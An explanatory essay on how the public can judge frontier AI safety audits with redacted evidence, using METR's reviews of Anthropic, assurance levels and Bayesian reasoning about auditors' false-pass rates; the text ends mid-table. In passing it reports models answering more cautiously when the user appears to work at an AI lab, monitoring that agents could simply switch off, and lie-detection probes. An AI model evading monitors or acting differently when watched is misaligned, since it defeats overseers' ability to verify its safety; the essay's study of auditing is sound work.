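# Trusting AI Safety Audits Whose Evidence Is Confidential

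## What does the public see when an audit's evidence is confidential?

In an AI safety audit, a third party examines the systems and practices of a company that builds AI and reports whether the company's claims about them are accurate. Auditors of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) increasingly rely on material they cannot share, such as test scores of unreleased models, internal documents and conversations with staff. They publish a conclusion, and readers must decide how much to believe it without seeing this material. Probability theory, the record of other industries and some recent cryptography are relevant to that decision.

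In a case from November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Over about eleven weeks, Anthropic supplied internal data and let METR interview employees, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

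Outsiders usually see the auditor's *verdict* and part of the account of how the auditor worked, but not the *confidential evidence* the auditor saw. They should distinguish all three. The verdict is the published conclusion, here that the pace had roughly doubled. The account covers who chose the questions, what the auditor could look at, and what the developer removed from the text.

METR stated that Anthropic had used its right to redact, quoted the company's purpose in doing so, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, and that much of the hidden material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The second warning should worry outsiders more, because readers who cannot see ambiguous evidence lose the chance to disagree with the auditor's interpretation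 of it.

Evidence can be kept from the public without being redacted. Earlier in 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

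### Evaluations, audits, reviews and certificates

People use the word "audit" for work of very different depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from evaluations. An *evaluation* measures or analyses a property of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, such as whether a model can write working exploit code. An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. A qualified party carries it out, then assures others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For frontier AI, the paper also requires the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information.

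A review of a developer's own report is narrower. The reviewer checks whether the evidence in the developer's written argument supports the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, called this a holistic review in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and distinguished it from replication, in which the assessor reruns the developer's tests. Someone who only reads a report will usually miss a mistake in how the developer ran a test. Reviewers can still disagree with a developer in useful ways. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

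A *certificate*, the briefest audit product, is a certification body's public declaration that an organisation conforms to a named standard.

Older kinds of assurance differ in what they make public. When accountants audit a listed company, the company publishes its financial statements and the auditor's opinion on whether they are fair in all material respects, so outsiders see both the full claim and the verdict on it. The auditor's working papers stay private. A SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, is restricted. The company typically shows it to customers under a nondisclosure agreement, and everyone else learns only that it exists, unless the company also commissions the shorter public version, SOC 3. ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Its certificate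 names the organisation, the scope and the dates of validity, while the audit report normally stays with the company. Because the standard covers management processes, the certificate does not show that a particular model is safe.

In all three cases, outsiders can at least look up the standard the auditor applied. But Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit of frontier AI involves. Favourable verdicts from two auditors may therefore mean quite different things, and outsiders can learn how they differ only from the accounts of the auditors' work.

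### Why the evidence stays confidential

The most familiar reason for withholding evidence is to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November assessment removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained further in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR had studied. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Commercial and safety concerns are both reasons to make the same deletions here, and an outsider cannot tell which carried more weight.

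Some material is dangerous to publish. In May 2025 Anthropic published a redacted version of its case that its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse met the company's own standard. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Safeguards Report* (2025), the internal version contains more detail on sensitive matters, including information that could help attackers. The same concern applies to cyberattacks, because a full description of how a safeguard works also shows attackers how to break it.

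Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates two further reasons for withholding evidence. The first is to avoid exposing known security weaknesses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, counts ten controls around the company's model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The second reason is specific to AI. Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents has weaknesses, including simple ways to switch the monitoring off. According to the post, the company described these only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Because developers train models on public text, a later model could learn from a published report how to escape its monitors.

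Test questions also lose their value when they are disclosed. A model that saw the questions during training can score well without having the ability being tested. Some of Anthropic's evaluations did leak into training data, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Auditors therefore have reason to hide their questions from the developer as well as the public, and Brundage and colleagues accordingly want test environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests.

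All five reasons are legitimate, but any of them can also be used to hide an unwelcome finding. For example, publishing a hole in a developer's security would be dangerous, but it would also embarrass the developer. In its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it redacts commercial secrets where disclosure would go further than "any commensurate public benefit" justifies. Anthropic makes that judgement itself, then shows the redacted text to some external reviewers and asks them to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. For an outsider, those comments are the main check on the company's judgement.

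### Where error and influence can enter

The first decision in an audit is its scope. An auditor can be right about everything examined and still mislead readers if the scope leaves out something important. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one component as if it represented the whole company. An auditor might establish that a developer's flagship product is well controlled but never examine a riskier internal model with broader permissions. Or the auditor might test one configuration while customers use another, with a relaxed filter or a newly enabled tool. The developer often helps choose the scope, since the contracts are custom-written and the public rarely sees their terms.

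Auditors with the least access depend on "representations", which are formal statements by company staff that something is true. More documents do not necessarily solve this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. No level of access can recover a record that nobody made. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the company ran traffic from its human-feedback contractors without its blocking biological classifiers (filters that stop dangerous exchanges), and the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. The company later searched the transcripts it had retained and found no evidence of concerning misuse. An auditor who arrived afterwards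 would have had to rely on the same search.

The auditor then has to judge what the evidence means. Scripps News reported that METR's own staff disagreed about some of what they saw at Anthropic. Familiarity may also bias that judgement. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's employees was a recipe for "cultural capture". Money is a more obvious influence, though less so for METR, which takes no payment for its assessments but has received access and free use of models from AI companies. The system being audited can also mislead auditors. Krywko described an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models identical tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average,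 but they would tend to make a developer look better.

Deciding what to redact takes judgement, and redactions can affect an audit's published conclusions as well as its evidence. Anthropic's deletions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration, so the public received a less precise conclusion than METR could have given. Proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies would bar developers from deleting findings merely because they are unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this would settle much, because she expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

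The last step is publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August document for METR. Anthropic could have redacted any passage or vetoed the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers reported that they changed no conclusions during the process. That is reassuring about the last two steps but has no bearing on the first two, because the three reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, as they disclosed. The absence of redactions means that Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but the reviewers may still have lacked relevant evidence.

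### What the auditor took on trust

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors could tell readers how much of a verdict rests on unchecked assumptions. The levels differ in time, access and the assumptions that remain, and the last of these is the most useful to an outsider.

| Level | Duration | Access | What a reader must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; a limited amount of internal information about it | The company's statements are true, its practice matches its documents, and it conceals nothing |
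| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the inner workings of key systems; internal safety documents; samples of logs; staff interviews | The sampled areas are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works as intended, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
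| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, inspections at short notice | Nobody has a wholly new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

The important difference is between the second and third rows. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but is unlikely to catch a company that is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. Their rough cost estimates range from $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement to several million dollars a year for the highest level.

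The wording of a verdict often shows its level. In the sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditor reports finding "no evidence" of a dangerous ability within three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, the auditor reports reproducing the company's own tests and confirming that the company followed its release procedure. The value of the AAL-1 conclusion depends on how hard the auditor looked.

Published reviews fit the scheme loosely. METR's November assessment used months of internal data and interviews, so it resembles AAL-2 in duration and access, but it concerned the pace of research more than the strength of safeguards. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues falls short of even AAL-1 on access because they worked from a document and did not test any system.

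The last column also understates an outsider's uncertainty. It lists what remains uncertain for someone who trusts the auditor and has the auditor's full reasoning. An outsider must also assume that the auditor is competent and candid, and that the redacted passages would not change a careful reader's mind.

### Words for degrees of belief

None of these assumptions is simply safe or unsafe, so an outsider needs a way to describe partial belief. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to switch the monitoring off, and a journalist thinks this is somewhat more likely than not, with a credence of 0.6. If an auditor then publishes a verdict on the claim, 0.6 is her *prior*, the credence she held before the verdict, and her credence after taking the verdict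 into account is her *posterior*. These labels are relative to a particular piece of news, so when a second auditor reports next month, this month's posterior will be her prior.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is true, and swapping the two can change it greatly. The auditor may be very likely to pass the monitoring system if it works. The journalist wants to know how likely the system is to work given that the auditor passed it, and this probability can be much lower. Similarly, most people who test positive for a rare disease may be healthy, even if the test catches nearly everyone who is ill.

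The journalist also has to be careful about what she infers, because she can't reason from the logs and interviews as the auditor can. She knows only that this auditor published a favourable verdict, with a particular scope and level of access, under a contract that gave the developer certain rights over the text.

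## How much should a favourable verdict change an outsider's mind?

How much a pass should change an outsider's mind depends mostly on how often the auditor would pass a false claim. Suppose a hospital manager is deciding whether to let the developer's AI agent work on patient records. She initially thinks there is a 0.70 probability that the developer's monitoring would catch an agent that tried to switch the monitoring off. She thinks the auditor would pass this claim with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.40 if it is false (the auditor's *false-pass rate*).

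Of 1,000 claims to which she would assign a credence of 0.70, about 700 would be true, and the auditor would pass 665 of those. The auditor would also pass 120 of the 300 false claims, so 85% of the 785 passes would be true. Of the 215 claims that failed, 35, or 16%, would be true. Her credence should therefore rise from 0.70 to 0.85 after a pass and fall to 0.16 after a fail.

The general formula is *Bayes' rule*. There are two ways to calculate the probability that a claim is true and also passes. One multiplies P(true) by P(pass | true), where the bar means "given". The other multiplies P(pass) by P(true | pass). The two products must be equal, and dividing both by P(pass) gives:

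P(true | pass) = P(true) × P(pass | true) / P(pass)

P(pass) is the probability that the claim is true and passes, plus the probability that it is false and passes. With the manager's numbers, this is 0.665 + 0.120 = 0.785.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false)

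The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Here it is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, so odds of 7 to 3 become about 5.5 to 1. This form separates the reader's starting opinion from her opinion of the auditor. The journalist who began at 0.60 and has the same view of the auditor should also multiply her odds by 2.4, which raises her probability to 0.78.

The table keeps the manager's prior at 0.70 and the pass rate for true claims at 0.95, and changes only the false-pass rate.

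| False-pass rate | Probability of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Credence after a pass | Credence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.680 | 19 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.785 | 2.4 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.935 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

All three auditors treat sound developers equally well and could publish the same favourable verdict. The manager can be nearly certain that the developer is sound if the verdict comes from the first auditor, but she learns almost nothing if it comes from the last.

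A single false-pass rate also hides how much the rate varies with the reason a claim is false. Suppose an auditor at one of Brundage and colleagues' two lower assurance levels passes 15% of claims that are false through honest error and 90% of those that are false because the developer is concealing something. If a third of false claims involve concealment, the overall false-pass rate is 0.40, as in the manager's case. A pass then lowers the manager's credence in an honest error from 0.20 to 0.04 but slightly raises her credence in concealment, from 0.10 to 0.11. She has good reason to worry less overall, but most of her remaining worry is about concealment, which this auditor could not check.

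### A pass can reassure only if a fail would have alarmed

Before the verdict arrives, the manager can work out both of her possible later credences. Weighted by how likely each verdict is, they average (0.785 × 0.847) + (0.215 × 0.163) = 0.70, which is where she started. The same would happen with any other numbers, because a true claim must either pass or fail:

P(true) = P(true and pass) + P(true and fail)
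= P(pass) × P(true | pass) + P(fail) × P(true | fail)

The second line uses only the definition of conditional probability and completes the proof. This rule is called the *conservation of expected evidence*. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives its older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, introduced the newer name in an August 2007 essay. His example was witch trials, where both a wicked life and a virtuous one counted as proof of guilt, since witches were supposed to feign virtue. Anyone who watched a single trial heard only half of this reasoning and might have found it plausible. *[SEQ RERUN] Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a later summary, concludes that one can seek evidence to test a theory but not to confirm it. Readers of an audit are like someone watching a single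 trial, since they see one verdict and have to work out how they would have interpreted the other.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had earlier defended a related principle called Reflection. It holds that if you knew you would have a certain credence tomorrow, you should have it today, so today's credence should equal the average of those you expect to have. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that the critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would impair his judgement. The theorem concerns the credence that Bayes' rule would give the manager, whereas Reflection concerns the credence she will in fact have. If she expects an impressive launch event to leave her 95% confident whatever the auditor's habits, she shouldn't become more confident now, and she should plan to distrust her reaction to the event.

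The theorem limits the size of a change in belief as well as its direction. Rearranged, it becomes:

P(pass) × rise after a pass = P(fail) × fall after a fail

For the manager, both sides equal about 0.115. If she thinks a pass is very likely, a pass can therefore raise her confidence only slightly, unless a fail would have lowered it a great deal.

There is also a ceiling on belief after a pass, and it does not depend on the false-pass rate. The probability that a claim is true and passes cannot be greater than the probability that it is true. Dividing both by P(pass) gives:

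P(true | pass) ≤ P(true) / P(pass)

If the manager had expected a pass with probability 0.95, a pass could have raised her confidence in the claim from 0.70 to at most 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. She thinks 30% of such claims are false but expects only 5% to fail, so even if every claim that fails is false, the auditor catches at most one false claim in six. When she thinks a pass is less likely than the claim is to be true, the fraction exceeds 1 and puts no limit on her confidence.

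Outsiders will often find it easier to estimate how likely a pass was than how likely a false pass was. They can look at what share of the auditor's earlier verdicts were favourable, though this record is misleading if unfavourable verdicts were never published.

Readers can test how far a pass should move them by asking how far a fail would have moved them. Suppose a supporter of the developer would have met a fail by arguing that the auditors had too little access or that their tests were unrealistic, and would have stayed at 0.70. He then has to stay at 0.70 after a pass too. If a fail would have moved him only to 0.65, and he gave a fail the manager's probability of 0.215, a pass can lift him only to 0.71. The test is hard to apply honestly in hindsight, because people who have just read a pass can easily imagine that they would have taken a fail seriously. It works better if readers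 write down, before the verdict is published, how they would react to each outcome.

Critics of the developer can consistently give little weight to a pass from a friendly auditor and a lot of weight to a fail. Suppose they think the auditor passes 99% of true claims and 90% of false ones. If they start with a probability of 0.70 that a claim is true, a pass raises it to 0.72 and a fail lowers it to 0.19. The small rise and the large fall balance because they expected a fail less than 4% of the time. They would be inconsistent if they treated the pass as worthless and the fail as informative while also thinking that a fail was quite likely.

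### What a verdict is worth to someone with a decision to make

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof about decisions that explains why the manager should want a verdict even if it can't be expected to change her average credence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

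Suppose the hospital gains 10 units of benefit from using the agent if the monitoring works, loses 30 if it doesn't, and gains or loses nothing by declining. Without an audit, using the agent is worth (0.70 × 10) − (0.30 × 30) = −2 on average, so the manager declines and gets 0. With the audit, she can use the agent after a pass and decline after a fail, which is worth (0.665 × 10) − (0.120 × 30) = 3.05 on average. Her average credence across the possible verdicts is the same as before, but she now uses the agent only when the monitoring is more likely to work.

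Good's general argument is that someone who sees the evidence before acting can choose the best action for each possible result. She could always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway, so her best plan cannot be worse on average than deciding without the evidence. Seeing the evidence is better only if some result would change her choice.

Many passes fail this condition. The manager should use the agent only if her credence is above 0.75, where the expected gain equals the expected loss. A pass from an auditor with a false-pass rate of 0.90 can raise her credence only to 0.71, so she would decline after either verdict, and the audit is worth nothing to her. The same is true of any auditor whose pass she had expected with probability 0.95, because the ceiling on her credence is then 0.74, which is still too low.

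Good's proof assumes that the evidence is free and that the person updates on it by Bayes' rule. A manager who took the pass from the 0.90 auditor at face value and used the agent would lose 1.45 units on average, compared with nothing if she had never read the verdict.

### When the auditor might pass everyone

The manager was confident about the auditor's error rates, but most outsiders are not. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, a 2002 paper by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, shows how to learn about both a hypothesis and a source's reliability from the same report. In their model, a fully reliable source always reports the truth, while a fully unreliable one gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whatever the truth is. The unreliable source differs from a liar, whose reports would tend to be false.

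The model is easy to adapt to an audit. Consider a sceptic who gives the safety claim a credence of 0.30. He thinks it equally likely that the auditor is strict, passing 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, or lax, passing everyone. He also thinks that the auditor's character has nothing to do with whether this claim is true. A pass can then arise in four ways:

| | Strict auditor | Lax auditor |
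|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.1425 | 0.30 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.15 |
| Claim false | 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.0175 | 0.70 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.35 |

The total probability of a favourable verdict is 0.66. Cases where the claim is true make up 0.2925 of that, so the outsider's credence in the claim rises from 0.30 to 0.44. Cases where the auditor is lax and passes everyone make up 0.50, so his credence that the auditor is lax rises from 0.50 to 0.76. The verdict makes him a little more confident in the developer and much less confident in the auditor. This is reasonable, because he gave a strict auditor only a 32% chance of passing the claim.

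The manager would go from 0.70 to 0.81 on the claim, and would put the probability that the auditor is lax at 0.60. The two readers would then disagree about the auditor as well as the claim, although they began with the same opinion of the auditor and read the same verdict.

People seem to reason somewhat like this. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, participants at first trusted a source less when it gave a positive report for an unlikely hypothesis. The experiment supported Bovens and Hartmann's account of how trust changes.

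Further favourable verdicts from the same auditor can lower the sceptic's confidence in the original claim. Suppose he learns that the auditor has also passed an unrelated claim that he thought equally doubtful. His credence that the auditor is lax rises to 0.91, and his credence in the original claim falls from 0.44 to 0.35. Bovens and Hartmann found a similar effect when one instrument tests two consequences of a single hypothesis. A second positive report can reduce confidence in the hypothesis if the instrument is probably unreliable, an unreliable instrument tends to give positive reports, and the tests are weak.

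A known fail has the opposite effect. In this model only a strict auditor ever fails anyone, so a single earlier fail on another claim would show that the auditor is strict. A pass would then raise the sceptic's confidence in the claim from 0.30 to 0.89. Real auditors do not fall into such distinct types, but some published fails on an auditor's record still give outsiders much better reason to believe its passes.

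The value of a second opinion depends on whether it comes from the same auditor. If the first auditor repeats the work and passes the same claim again, the sceptic's confidence in the claim rises only from 0.44 to 0.45, since a lax auditor would also have passed it twice. A pass from a second auditor, about whom he has the same doubts, raises it to 0.60 instead. Bovens and Hartmann proved that a second independent source is not always better. If an unreliable source would rarely give positive reports, repeated positives from one source are good evidence that it is reliable, and this can outweigh the benefit of a second source. But in their model, a second source is better whenever an unreliable source gives positive reports at least half the time, which is the relevant case for anyone worried about lenient auditors.

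The calculation assumes that the two auditors' errors are independent. If both auditors work only from the developer's own report, they can make the same mistake, so the second favourable verdict is weaker evidence than calculated.

### Where real error rates could come from

The most direct way to measure a false-pass rate is to plant faults. Someone at the developer switches off part of the monitoring or alters a log without telling the auditors, then records whether they notice. The share of planted faults they miss is an estimate of the false-pass rate for faults of that type.

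Small trials of this kind leave a lot of uncertainty. An auditor who finds all 20 planted faults could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 5%, the auditor would have to find 59 planted faults without missing any. Testers can also plant only the faults they have thought of.

Repeat audits can show how often auditors err without anyone knowing the right answers in advance. If two teams separately judge the same claims and disagree on 20% of them, at least one team is wrong each time, so their error rates must average at least 10%. The overlap between their findings also helps estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team caught half of the first team's flaws, so it may have caught about half of all flaws, which would mean there are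 about 20 in total. Between them the teams found 16, leaving about 4 that neither saw. If some flaws are hard for everyone to see, both teams will tend to miss the same ones and this estimate will be too low.

A third source is research on how an auditor's accuracy changes with access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out audit tasks. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it could access. Access started with the model's outputs alone and extended inwards through its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation.

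The benefit of access depended heavily on the task. In the first task, the probes estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of fairness, across 1,650 small models. More queries cut the larger probes' error by 0.04 to 0.10, but seeing the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need to look inside.

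The second task is closer to the worry about deceptive developers. The developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, one chosen to look plausible, and the probe had to detect the switch. Each probe's score was its AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

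Probes that saw only the model's final predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. Seeing the raw number behind each prediction raised the score by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. Adding the middle layer made almost no difference, and adding the first layer raised the score by another 0.05. If an auditor had access only to outputs, a pass on this question would have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the manager should stay at 0.70.

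The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 example transcripts but no access to the hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to more layers improved the scores little for most of the models.

Those scores were for the type of lie the probes were trained on. On other types, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one type, in which a model chooses a different answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made the results on new types slightly worse, perhaps because the probes picked up peculiarities of the lies in the training data. Tests that use planted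 faults have the same weakness, and an auditor's success against familiar faults may be poor evidence of how well it would find unfamiliar ones.

An AUROC can be converted only roughly to a false-pass rate, because the false-pass rate also depends on how suspicious a reply must be before the auditor fails it. Assume that suspicion scores for honest replies and lies follow bell curves of equal width, and that the auditor sets the threshold so that 95% of honest replies pass. An AUROC of 0.99 then corresponds to a false-pass rate of about 0.05, and 0.67 to about 0.85. A favourable verdict would raise the manager's confidence from 0.70 to 0.98 in the first case, but only to 0.72 in the second.

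These results are better evidence about which kinds of access matter than about the error rate of any real auditor. The models in the first two tasks had only five input features, and the researchers trained the probes on examples with known answers, which real auditors rarely have. Most of the comparisons concern single replies, while an auditor's verdict usually covers a whole system or company. Goyal and colleagues say that their results do not represent all audit tasks.

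An earlier experiment came closer to planting a fault in a whole system. Researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it queries did not. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but a handful of teams and one hidden objective are too few to establish how often auditors would find such a fault.

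### Whether the numbers mean anything

An obvious objection is that this arithmetic uses invented figures. Nobody has measured how likely a particular auditor is to pass a false claim about a particular monitoring system. Writing 0.40 instead of "fairly often" may only make a guess look like a measurement, and a reader who wants to trust the developer can choose whatever figure gives the answer she wants.

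The objection is right about the precision. If the manager can say only that her prior is between 0.50 and 0.80, and that the auditor passes 90% to 100% of true claims and 20% to 60% of false ones, then her credence after a pass could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95. She should report that range, not its midpoint.

Giving ranges also has a theoretical drawback. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, under some plausible theories of how they should decide. Such a person may not be able to assume that a free verdict is always worth having. The analysis depends on an approach to decisions made in several steps, which the paper describes as open to dispute.

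But even ranges rule out many conclusions, and the conservation rule and the ceiling hold for every combination of numbers within them. Readers can also work backwards from a conclusion to the assumption behind it. Someone who began at 0.70 and is 99% sure after a pass must believe that the auditor passes no more than about 2% of false claims. To be 95% sure, he must believe the rate is 12% or less. He may have no exact figure in mind, but readers can ask him why he thinks this auditor, with this access, passes so few false claims.

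A decision often requires knowing even less about the auditor. If the auditor passes 95% of true claims, the manager's threshold of 0.75 requires only a false-pass rate below about 0.74. A pass would justify using the agent whether the rate is 0.20 or 0.60, so she doesn't have to choose between them. Her doubts about the prior matter more. If the prior were 0.50 instead of 0.70, the false-pass rate would have to be below about 0.32, and she would need to know much more about the auditor.

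## When should an outsider adopt the auditor's judgement?

Outsiders could ignore evidence they cannot see or adopt the auditor's conclusion as their own, but neither rule works as a general policy. Both have some sense behind them, and either would spare outsiders the work of estimating the auditor's error rates.

A reader who gives an auditor's pass no weight must think that the auditor passes false claims as often as true ones. That is a strong claim and needs support, even though the reader can fairly object that no outsider can check the confidential evidence and that the developer often decided what to hide.

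The rule would also exclude much of what people ordinarily count as knowledge. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think an expert has that evidence. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done the whole experiment, so each relied on colleagues' work without being able to check it fully. If it were irrational to rely on unseen evidence, none of them could rationally have believed their own result.

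In Hardwig's example, a physicist who doubted the result could ask for the data or repeat the experiment, and the researchers knew this. Outsiders can't check a redacted audit in these ways. Hardwig shows that depending on others can be rational, but outsiders still need reasons to depend on a particular auditor, especially when nobody else can check its work.

Philosophers call the opposite rule *expert deference*. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the usual formula, in which H is the claim:

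P(H | the expert's credence in H is x) = x

If a weather app reports a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday, someone who defers to it adopts a credence of 0.30, whatever she thought before. If she instead updated on the report using Bayes' rule, her prior would still affect her new credence.

The two approaches can conflict. Suppose an auditor reports 90% confidence in the developer's monitoring. If the hospital manager, who began at 0.70, adopts that figure, she is treating the report as having a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. The sceptic, who began at 0.30, would have to give it a ratio of 21 to reach the same figure. Both can be right to defer if their priors differ only because they know different things, all of which the auditor already knows. If their priors differ for other reasons, at least one of them is giving the auditor too much or too little credit.

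Deference also assumes that the expert is *calibrated*, meaning that 90% of the claims they give a probability of 0.90 are true. Roussos accepts that real experts fall short of this, but thinks deference can still be reasonable, partly because laypeople don't know in which direction the experts err. This defence is weaker for AI audits. Developers often help choose the scope and may control the text, so outsiders have some reason to expect errors in the developer's favour. If the manager thinks that only 75% of the claims this auditor puts at 0.90 are true, she should adopt 0.75 for those claims.

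Public officials have a further reason for caution, because they must justify their reliance on experts to other people. In *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, Ward (2016) criticises the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's defence of strong deference, in which an authority's belief replaces a layperson's own reasons instead of being added to them. He argues that only weak deference is appropriate in law, or wherever reliance on experts can be publicly justified.

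### Knowing more and reasoning better

An auditor might deserve deference because it has seen more than the outsider or because it is better at judging what the evidence means. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, called these a *database expert* and an *analyst expert*. If the auditor knows everything the outsider knows and more, the formula above applies. For an analyst expert, the formula needs to include the outsider's own evidence, E:

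P(H | E, and the auditor's credence in H given E is x) = x

The outsider should adopt the credence the auditor would have after taking E into account. This matters whenever the outsider learns something the auditor did not know.

Suppose the auditor was 90% confident that the monitoring would catch an agent that tried to switch it off. Two months later, a newspaper reports that an agent at the developer ran for an hour with the monitoring off before anyone noticed. The manager should ask how confident the auditor would be if it knew about the incident. If she stayed at 90%, she would ignore the incident. If she updated her own prior of 70% on the incident alone, she would discard everything the auditor had learned.

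If nobody can tell her, she can update from 0.90 herself. Suppose she thinks such an incident is five times as likely if the monitoring is unreliable as if it is reliable. The odds that it is reliable then fall from 9:1 to 1.8:1, a probability of 0.64, which is below the 0.75 she needs before using the agent.

The factor of five is the doubtful part, because it should be the factor for someone who has seen the confidential evidence. The auditor might know that the developer deliberately turned off the monitoring for a test, in which case the incident matters little. Or the developer might have assured the auditor that no agent could do this. The incident would then cast doubt on the developer's other assurances, and the manager should lower her credence further.

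Auditors could help by publishing some of these conditional judgements, such as which later events would make them withdraw a conclusion. The standard model of deference covers only an expert's unconditional probability for the claim, and Roussos designed his model partly so that laypeople could also defer to an expert's conditional probabilities.

Some readers may be better analysts than the auditor. A security researcher might want to draw her own conclusion from the auditor's evidence, but she can't if the evidence is redacted.

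### What a one-word verdict leaves out

Both formulas require the auditor's credence, which a bare "pass" does not give. Suppose the manager's auditor privately sorts its findings into strong passes, marginal passes and fails, with these probabilities:

| Private finding | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Manager's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pass | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.97 |
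| Marginal pass | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.70 |
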